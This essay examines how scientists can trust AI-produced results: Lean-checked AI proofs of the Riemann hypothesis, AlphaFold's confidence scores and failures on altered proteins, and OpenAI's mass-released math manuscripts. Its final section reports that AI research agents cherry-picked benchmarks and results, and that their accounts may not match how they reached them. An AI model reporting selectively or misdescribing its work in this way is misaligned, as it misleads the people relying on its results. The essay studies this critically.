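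There is no sign that Claude cheated in this way. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. But Kumar's false proof worked by bypassing Lean's outer layers and sending a definition straight to the kernel. Maier reports that some of the Riemann code also skips the outer layers' checks. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernels as the only safeguard.

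Breitner set out to build a kernel that comes with a proof that it is sound. He first tried to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, but it was too slow. Claude then wrote con-leche and a general proof about it, under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means that every expression can be read as a set in a way that makes all the accepted theorems true. Con-leche therefore can't accept a contradiction, because no reading could make a contradiction true.

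This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but it is still a large improvement. For a false theorem to get through, the proof about con-leche would have to contain a mistake that the official kernel missed, and the theorem would have to exploit that mistake and also pass nanoda. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could also let an error through. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows the same procedure. The Lean and Mathlib communities list both con-leche and con-ron among the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof.

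On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the same proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had already checked the long version, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six kernels accepted the shorter version. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about six weeks, though few people would understand it.

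### What must still be trusted

Anyone who accepts the theorem also relies on the consistency of Lean's logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory stay consistent when we add infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist, and some mathematicians may doubt that they do.

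They don't need to believe in them to accept this theorem, as long as adding them causes no contradiction. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about ordinary whole numbers:

- For every n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n).

For n = 10,080, for example, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, the sum would exceed the limit for some n, and a long enough calculation would show it. Lean could reproduce that calculation, so both the hypothesis and its negation could be proved in Lean, and its logic would be inconsistent. According to Maier, volunteers have already combined Alpöge's proof with earlier work to derive Robin's inequality in Lean.

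More awkwardly, Claude was involved at nearly every stage. It found the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Goldman would also tell a novice to consider Anthropic's interests, and the company had made its stock-market debut the day before the announcement. This would be a serious objection if the evidence were only Claude's or Anthropic's word, but a human wrote nanoda, and Sutherland published the exported proof for anyone to download. A sceptic with a large enough computer can therefore run nanoda on it without involving Claude; the run took Sutherland less than half an hour. Most mathematicians will never do so and will rely, as they do elsewhere, on other people's testimony that the proof passed.

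### Earlier proofs that nobody could survey

Mathematicians had a similar argument half a century ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used a computer to check them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He held that a proof must be convincing, formalisable in principle, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. Nobody could survey the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem partly by a kind of experiment, as physicists know their results. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon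 so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that accepting a computer's result was similar, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

Tymoczko was right that people who rely on such a proof need evidence about a machine. But a long calculation by hand also depends on fallible memory and attention, and we know only from experience that people are reliable at it. Lean also makes Claude's case different from Simon's, because Claude had to supply every step and nobody has to accept the Riemann hypothesis on Claude's word. They need to rely only on a much simpler machine that checks the steps. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used Coq, another proof assistant, to check a proof of the four-colour theorem in the same way.

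In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of packing equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The proof combined some 300 pages of argument with a great deal of computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for several years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales therefore spent the next decade leading a project to formalise the whole proof in two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and finished in 2014.

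Being able to read a proof doesn't guarantee much either. On the day Alpöge released his, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months going through the draft. Yet some eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems in the argument (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

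### Verified but not understood

A mathematician may be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true but have no idea why. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) built an argument about AI in science around this problem a month before the proof appeared. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People would be right to use it, but they could not tell why a vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

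In their view, one indispensable aim of science is understanding that a human community shares and passes on to new members. Such a community can explain its results and challenge them, and it keeps the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI. They call a finding *verified* if someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, such as replication or a proof checker. It is *understood* only if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose four rules:

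- A paper that reports an AI's result should state whether any human can explain why the result holds.
- An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands should say so.
- Funders should pay for the work of coming to understand such findings, and institutions should give credit for it.
- This work should start with findings whose failure would do the most harm, that many others depend on, or that affect which questions people choose to pursue.

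Scientists have always relied on things they don't understand themselves, as Hardwig's physicists did. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in those cases someone else in the community did understand, and people could question that person, but there may be no such person for an AI's proof. They think mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program that checked the cases.

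The distinction fits the Riemann proof well. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked it last of three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. It would also be a high priority for further work, because thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

But one of Heidari and Mohseni's main reasons for wanting understanding is weaker in mathematics than elsewhere. They argue that a society needs it to notice when the systems it relies on go wrong. While a drug that nobody understands may fail in a new group of patients, a theorem stays true in new applications, so someone who uses the Riemann hypothesis to bound the number of primes loses little by not knowing the proof. Understanding is still valuable for its own sake and for finding further theorems.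 Those are good reasons to study the proof, but they give less support to a rule that every later paper should carry a warning.

Human mathematics doesn't always meet the standard either. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups took tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* no human had fully understood it. Axiom says that while formalising the proof it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. Heidari and Mohseni can answer that many people each understood a part. That is a fair reply, but it makes understanding a matter of degree, as they accept, so a label that says whether "any human" can explain a result is too crude. On the day Alpöge released his proof, he could describe its strategy and knew which older method it came from, but he could not have defended every part.

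They also concede that understanding results that already work takes time away from finding new ones. This loss may be small if a formal proof can help people understand. When the mathematician Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own theorems, a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant for navigating the "thick jungle" of the argument.

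Similar efforts to explain the Riemann proof began almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in a single estimate about sums over primes. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft, written with three AI systems, meant to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. So far the draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other hypotheses that it does not prove.

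Lean's guarantee doesn't cover explanations like these. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, a theorem about fluid flow, does not match the written proof. Lean's kernel can accept the code even when the accompanying prose contains a mistake, so someone who wants to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true will have to check a long written argument or rely on people who have.

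## AlphaFold: relying on a prediction system that nobody fully understands

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Mathematicians could accept a proof that nobody had read because a small program can check each step, but no program can check AlphaFold's predictions in this way. The only sure way to check a prediction is to determine the protein's shape in a laboratory, and biologists use AlphaFold largely to avoid doing that.

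### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 main kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. By the early 1970s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had established that, in the right conditions, the order of the amino acids contains the information needed for folding. Biologists then spent decades trying to predict shapes from these sequences. Measuring a shape directly, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, is slow and expensive. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, held only about 170,000 structures.

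DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained AlphaFold on this archive. The system predicted a shape for a sequence whose structure biologists already knew, and an algorithm then adjusted millions of numbers inside it to reduce the error. AlphaFold also uses an alignment, a table of similar sequences, mostly from other species. The alignment helps because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. AlphaFold can also use the known structures of related proteins as templates.

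AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how they bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The public AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predictions, over a thousand times the number of structures in the Protein Data Bank in 2020. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

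AlphaFold's engineers can inspect every number in it, but nobody can say what rule of folding, if any, those numbers encode, so it is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold doesn't derive a structure from an explicit theory of folding. Biologists have no general theory of that kind to compare AlphaFold with.

### Blind tests

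The main test of these systems is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. The organisers find laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure, and publish only its sequence. Research groups submit predictions before the structure is known, so they can't tune their systems to the answer. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. In the latest round, CASP (2026) received tens of thousands of predictions from over 100 research centres.

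DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 (*Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era*, course notes, 2023). In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, on a scale where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. According to CASP, predictions of complexes, in which several molecules bind together, became far more accurate in 2022, but progress in some areas seemed to level off in 2024.

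*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych et al., 2025) reports that the large majority of methods in the 2024 round, especially the successful ones, included at least one version of AlphaFold. Agreement between two entrants may therefore add little evidence that a prediction is correct, as with the brain imaging packages that made the same assumption about noise.

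The 2026 results came out at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a Xinhua report based on information from the centre. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and chooses among their candidate structures. AlphaFold's database is also no longer the largest. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a far larger open atlas of predictions from a newer system, ESMFold2.

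Even general-purpose AI models can now predict protein structures. Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but much worse when they couldn't. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models mostly remember biological data from their training, and critics have made a similar charge against AlphaFold.

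CASP is strong evidence of how accurately AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins like the ones it uses. Those are proteins that researchers thought worth studying and managed to measure, so they aren't a random sample of the 200 million in the database. A protein with no fixed shape, for example, is unlikely to be among them.

### What a confidence score means

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It predicts another score, the local distance difference test, which scientists can calculate only when they have the real structure. They measure the distances from one amino acid to its neighbours and calculate the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) If the shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the amino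 acid's score is their average, 82.5.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) explains that a pLDDT above 70 generally means the protein's backbone is right, and one above 90 means the prediction probably agrees closely with experiment. Because the score is local, it can be high throughout a protein even if AlphaFold has put two halves at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold gives separate scores for how the parts fit together.

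Biologists can rely on these scores only if AlphaFold has good confidence calibration, which is the match between how sure a system says it is and how often it is right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions and attaches to each a probability that it is accurate enough to use:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
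| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The system is well calibrated at 90% and 50% but overconfident at 70%. Weighted by the number of predictions in each row, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 3 percentage points, which most users would accept.

But suppose that 500 of the 600 predictions in the top row are for proteins with close relatives in the training data, and that 480 of them are correct. The other 100 are for unfamiliar proteins, and 60 are correct. The total is still 540 out of 600, so the system looks perfectly calibrated at 90%, but it is right for 96% of the familiar proteins and only 60% of the unfamiliar ones. A biologist who studies unfamiliar proteins should read "90%" as 60%, but she couldn't learn that from the table.

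Scientists can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, converted AlphaFold's confidence scores for the surfaces where proteins meet to probabilities that the prediction is good enough. They used isotonic calibration, which replaces each score with the success rate of past predictions with similar scores, and never gives a higher score a lower probability. In the table, this would change 70% to 60% but would not change the 90% row, so it would not help with unfamiliar proteins unless someone calibrated their scores separately.

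### Confident errors

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 maps of electron density, which crystallographers use to work out where the atoms are. Many predictions matched the maps very closely. Among amino acids for which AlphaFold's confidence score (pLDDT) was above 90, the typical error was about 0.6 Å, but roughly one in ten was more than 2 Å out of place.

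An error of 2 Å can matter a great deal to someone designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein. If 11 amino acids line the pocket and each independently has a 90% chance of being in the right place, the chance that all 11 are right is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. The real figure is probably higher because errors tend to occur together, but high scores for every amino acid still don't guarantee that the whole pocket is right.

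AlphaFold does particularly badly on proteins that switch between two shapes. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues reported in 2024 that it predicted both shapes for only one of seven such proteins outside its training data, even after they generated about 280,000 structures. For proteins probably in the training data, it succeeded about a third of the time. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to favour the wrong structures. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites several studies that attribute AlphaFold's successes to memorisation.

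A broader test of unfamiliar proteins gave more encouraging results. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) compared predictions with measured structures for 100 proteins whose sequences were less than 30% similar to anything in the archive when AlphaFold 3's training data ended, in September 2021. AlphaFold 3's confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.59 for single proteins and 0.72 for complexes. The scores therefore still indicate accuracy for unfamiliar sequences, though far from perfectly.

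Feldman and colleagues put more weight on a different result. AlphaFold usually generates five candidate structures and ranks them by confidence, but AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate one first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the wrong one usually makes little difference because the candidates are often nearly identical. On a scale from 0 to 1, it lowered the score by an average of about 0.01 for the overall shape and 0.03 for the surfaces where proteins meet. The largest drops were 0.17 and over 0.40, respectively.

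Feldman and colleagues also searched the older archive for the structure most similar to each of their 200 test proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores tended to be higher when the archive held a similar shape, with a correlation of 0.39 for single proteins and 0.51 for those with unfamiliar sequences. They take this as a sign that the scores partly measure familiarity. That may be so, but if AlphaFold is more accurate on familiar shapes, a well-calibrated score should also be higher for them. To show that the scores mislead, someone would have to find that they are higher for familiar shapes even when the predictions are no more accurate.

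### Physics or familiar patterns?

AlphaFold 3 predicts where a small molecule binds to a protein very well. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives the model's success rate on a standard benchmark as 80.5%, or 93.2% when the user specifies the binding pocket. According to Masters and colleagues, a traditional physics-based program succeeds about 60% of the time when it is also given the pocket. But critics suspect that some of the benchmark's answers resemble structures in AlphaFold 3's training data.

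Masters and colleagues looked for a test in which a system relying on physics would give a different answer from one relying on memory. They started with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. CDK2 holds the negatively charged ATP partly through positively charged amino acids. They changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP and had AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems predict the structure again. When they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, every system still put the ATP in the same place. When they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, some predictions shifted the ATP but kept it in or near the pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. They got similar results when they replaced each amino acid with one of opposite character.

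They then simulated the physics. With the natural protein, the ATP was in the pocket 61% of the time. With glycine it was there 42% of the time, so the prediction that it would stay there was not clearly wrong. With the other two changes it was never there, so the predictions that it would stay were almost certainly wrong. The simulation relies on its own assumptions about the forces between atoms, and nobody made the altered proteins to check.

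CDK2 was in the training data, but three of the four systems, including AlphaFold 3, gave much the same result with MEK1, an enzyme that wasn't. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among predictions with confidence scores above 80, it put the small molecule in the right place 78% of the time when the pocket was intact, and still did so between 42% and 52% of the time after they wrecked the pocket. When they replaced ATP's negative charges with several positive ones, it moved ATP part of the way out. AlphaFold 3 evidently responds to some of these changes, but often far too little.

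Feldman and colleagues found the same with whole proteins. They changed up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing replacements likely to destroy the structure. With 40% changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall shape for single proteins. With 20% changed, its average confidence stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a good prediction. Whether the original protein resembled the training data made no noticeable difference. ESMFold, an older relative of ESMFold2, doesn't use alignments, and its predictions changed after far fewer replacements, although it is less accurate on ordinary proteins.

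Feldman and colleagues didn't measure the real shapes of their altered proteins, and a few may have kept the original fold, but it is very unlikely that most did. One probable reason for AlphaFold's errors is that a search for relatives of an altered sequence finds the same relatives as before, so much of the input hardly changes. Another is that the training data consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins, so AlphaFold has had little chance to learn what a ruined protein looks like.

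Anyone who uses AlphaFold assumes that the protein's sequence folds into a stable shape. This is usually safe for natural proteins, since evolution tends to eliminate those that don't fold properly, but much less safe for a protein that someone has designed or damaged. According to the AlphaFold database's own guidance, nobody has validated the system for predicting the effects of mutations.

Independent checks can help. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,766 designed proteins in which physics-based calculations helped identify those that really bound their targets, even after allowing for the prediction system's confidence. Flawed predictions may also still be useful. According to *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold 2's structures looked worse than laboratory ones at reproducing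 how known molecules bind, but searches for new molecules found about as many with either kind of structure, and of about the same quality.

### Who can answer for AlphaFold?

Koskinen thinks systems like AlphaFold undermine the usual account, on which collaborative science needs trust in people who can answer for their work. That account covers instruments because somebody understands them. A biologist who doesn't know how a microscope works can trust the people who built it. But if a system is essentially opaque even to its developers, Koskinen argues, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it works, so trust in the system can't rest on trust in people who can vouch for it.

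Koskinen doesn't think we can solve the problem by treating the scientist and the AI as a single extended agent, with the human part taking responsibility for both. Some philosophers allow such agents only if the human can monitor the machine's workings, which is impossible with an opaque system. Andy Clark doesn't require this monitoring, but without it the scientist is responsible for something she doesn't understand.

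Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility. Peters argues that scientists can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding how it works inside, if they design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents, for example, don't know everything that goes on in their three-year-old's brain, which is more complex than any AI, but they are still answerable for the damage he does. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no researcher could take responsibility for her own conclusions.

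The point about researchers is the stronger of the two. Parents can pay for a window their son broke without understanding why he threw the ball, but that doesn't qualify them to vouch for his account of it. Biologists need someone who can vouch for AlphaFold's output, not just someone to blame. Peters can answer that the weaker meaning includes ensuring the system is reliable. He also worries that Koskinen's standard would let AI companies escape blame too easily by saying that nobody can be responsible for an opaque system.

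AlphaFold's developers can answer for much about the system. They know what they trained it on and how it did in blind tests, and the database's guidance includes a warning not to rely on it for mutations. A biologist who ignores the warning and gets a wrong answer is mostly to blame. This supports Peters's view.

But part of Koskinen's worry remains. OPERA's physicists traced their error to a loose connector, so they could correct it and work out which measurements it had affected. When AlphaFold gives high confidence to the wrong position for a loop of protein, its developers may be unable to find out why, or which of the other 200 million predictions share the fault. They can retrain and retest the system, but that is a slower and less certain remedy. In a further reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) correctly points out that all empirical science involves some risk of being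 wrong, but an error is easier to accept if people can find its cause.

### Whether reliability is enough

In *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025), Jakob Ortmann uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without anyone understanding everything it has learned, as long as trustworthy researchers have convincingly established by experiment that it is reliable in a given context. Scientists therefore still need to trust people, but that trust moves from those who built the system to those who tested it.

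This fits how biologists came to accept AlphaFold. They had good reason to believe CASP's assessors, who knew the measured structures and did not need to know how AlphaFold had reached its predictions. But Ortmann's argument depends on the words "in a given context". CASP established AlphaFold 2's reliability for natural proteins of the kinds that laboratories can measure. If we count a protein with half its pocket replaced as a different context, nobody has established AlphaFold's reliability there, and Ortmann's view correctly implies that we should not rely on it. It is hard, though, to know where one context ends and another begins before the errors turn up. AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule correctly in MEK1's intact pocket, even though the protein was unfamiliar. The errors appeared when the pocket was damaged, and a list of familiar and unfamiliar proteins would not have revealed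 that.

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that none of the usual grounds for reliance carries over to deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold. He argues that the track record of deep learning in general is weak evidence about a particular model, and that nobody publishes all the failures. A model's own results on test data are better evidence, but they support its use only on new cases like the test cases. Training can produce several models that do equally well on a test and then behave quite differently in use. Unusual cases may also be much more common in the world than in the test data. Because the model is opaque, scientists can't inspect it to see where it will fail.

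Duede also doesn't think we can rely on such a model the way we rely on an instrument. A Geiger counter works because radiation causes an electrical charge in it. People can rely on a physical process like this before they understand it, as Galileo relied on telescopes without a good theory of lenses. A computer simulation has no such causal link to what it represents, but it uses equations and methods that people can justify. AlphaFold has neither advantage, because the real protein doesn't cause its output and nobody knows what principles it applies.

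Duede follows Hardwig in holding that we may defer to experts only because somebody can examine their reasons. Even if AlphaFold has reasons for a prediction, nobody can examine them. Tools that show which parts of the input affected the output let us estimate how a model's output would change with a different input, but we don't judge a colleague's reasons that way.

Duede still believes that relying on deep learning can be justified, but thinks it needs a new kind of justification. He suggests studying the models themselves by observation and experiment. Masters and Feldman's work is a good example, since they changed the input in ways whose effect they could predict and observed what happened. It also confirms his warning about track records, because AlphaFold 3's excellent scores on intact proteins did not indicate how it would perform on damaged ones.

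His case about instruments seems too strong. Anyone who calibrates an instrument needs some reason to think that new inputs resemble the known ones, as LIGO's physicists did. Biologists have such a reason for natural proteins. Related proteins usually keep the same shape even when most of their amino acids differ, and the alignments contain traces of which parts touch. This explains why AlphaFold's successes should extend to natural proteins that nobody has measured, even though it doesn't reveal what AlphaFold computes. The same reasoning explains why they needn't extend to a randomly altered sequence, since evolution never tested it. It gives much less support for trusting AlphaFold to give the exact position of every atom in a drug's binding site.

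Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) offered a more general answer in *Grounds for Trust*. Their view, computational reliabilism, extends to computers the reliabilism that Kappel used to defend trust in colleagues. A person who believes a computer's result doesn't have to see inside the process that produced it, but she does need signs that it is reliable. According to Koskinen, Durán and Formanek name four:

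- verification and validation, which check that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which looks at whether the results hold up when assumptions or inputs change
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Koskinen accepts that this describes how scientists use AI, but objects that it ignores the difference between trust and reliance. The objection is fair, since people have to do the checks and report them honestly. Ortmann's condition about trustworthy testers would address it.

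The four signs are mixed for AlphaFold. CASP is unusually good validation, and AlphaFold has a long and mostly successful history of use. Experts can spot overlapping atoms or a charged molecule in a pocket that should repel it. But robustness can mislead. People normally take it as a good sign when small changes to the input barely affect the result, but AlphaFold 3's predictions wrongly stayed stable even when the changes should have destroyed the protein. A scientist can tell good stability from bad only if she already knows something about how the result should change. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires knowledge of proteins, even though it doesn't require understanding how AlphaFold works inside.

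### Are the predictions scientific knowledge?

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2024), Daria Zakharova criticises computational reliabilism on different grounds. She argues that the usual checks can't establish AlphaFold's reliability for proteins of unknown structure, because there is neither a measurement nor a theory to compare the prediction with. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out using any instrument on anything new. Scientists regularly measure protein structures after AlphaFold has predicted them, and the results are evidence about similar proteins that they haven't measured. But her objection does apply to kinds of protein for which hardly any measurements exist.

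Zakharova's main concern is what status the predictions have. She presents three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are scientific knowledge themselves.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, which means that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

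If an untested AlphaFold prediction is knowledge, then by the second claim it must follow from a principle of folding that is also knowledge. No human knows such a principle, so it could only be inside AlphaFold, where nobody can access it. But by the third claim, nothing so opaque can be scientific knowledge.

She supports the first claim by pointing out that scientists use structures from the database without testing them first, just as they do with measured structures. For the second, she compares two kinds of prediction. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. If a guru had a good record of guessing future Nobel Prizes, that record alone would not give the guru scientific knowledge of the next one.

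Zakharova gives up the third claim, relying on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that science as a whole can know something that no individual scientist knows. In his account, a social system has knowledge if it produces statements, has ways to filter out false ones, and uses the results in further work. AlphaFold's predictions fit this description fairly well. Song (2026) similarly argues that AlphaFold's reliability comes from how its predictions are connected to other scientific work and to the communities that use it. Zakharova goes further and suggests that the principle of folding inside AlphaFold may also be part of what science knows.

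This last step depends on AlphaFold containing such a principle. Zakharova acknowledges that it may have learned shortcuts instead, but doesn't pursue the question. The tests by Masters and Feldman make that possibility hard to ignore. A principle of protein folding should let us predict when a protein will no longer fold, and AlphaFold 3 often can't predict this. It may contain a good rule that is limited to natural proteins, but the second claim would then need a different defence.

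It seems better to weaken the second claim. Zakharova considers a weaker version, in which a prediction counts as knowledge if a method that filters out errors well produced it from enough data. She objects that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable and leaves the connection to an underlying principle unexplained. But biologists most need to know how well the method filters out errors, and that varies from protein to protein. A high-scoring prediction for an ordinary enzyme with many measured relatives could count as knowledge, while a prediction for a heavily altered protein would not, however high its score.

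Someone could also give up the first claim and treat every unmeasured structure as a hypothesis, as Terwilliger's title suggests. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, nobody has individually verified most of these structures, and nobody understands why AlphaFold predicted them. Zakharova answers that calling them hypotheses makes no practical difference, because scientists use them just as they use measured structures. But crystallographers often use an AlphaFold prediction as a first guess when interpreting X-ray data, then move the atoms wherever the data disagree with it.

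## AI research agents: relying on a system that produces results and also reports on them

A biologist who uses AlphaFold chooses the protein, and AlphaFold returns a shape with confidence scores. An AI research agent, by contrast, carries out several steps of a research task by itself and reports the outcome. It may choose the method, write and run the code, discard failed attempts and write up the rest with a confidence estimate for the answer. Its user relies on its results, as with an instrument, and also on its account of how it got them, as with a colleague.

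Unlike a blood analyser, an AI research agent can run a statistical analysis 40 different ways and report only the result that looks best. If a drug has no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 40 independent analyses will look significant. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes how Luo and colleagues examined two open-source systems that write whole research papers. They found four kinds of fault, including choosing favourable benchmarks and picking results after the fact. These faults are easy to miss in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the systems' logs and code to detect them.

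Human scientists also pick which results to report, but their colleagues can question them, and anyone caught doing this may lose their reputation. Mo points out that an agent has no career to lose, and that its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached its result.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from a model it had not released. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the company said almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI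 had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, or about 156. OpenAI promised to add more, and in November Kevin Buzzard put the share at about 45% of the papers. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the statements in the collection did. The match was easy to check for one of the most important results, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, because the formal statement took nine lines and used the definition in Lean's shared library. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later also implies this result.

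For the other 216 or so results, a reader had only the manuscript. OpenAI warned in the released files that some of these might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and with it a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*). Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in research mathematics.

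The manuscripts also depend on one another elsewhere. A 62-page proof settles whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Hardwig described similar chains among physicists, but each person in those chains was a different specialist. Here the same model wrote all three papers, so a kind of mistake it tends to make could occur in each of them.

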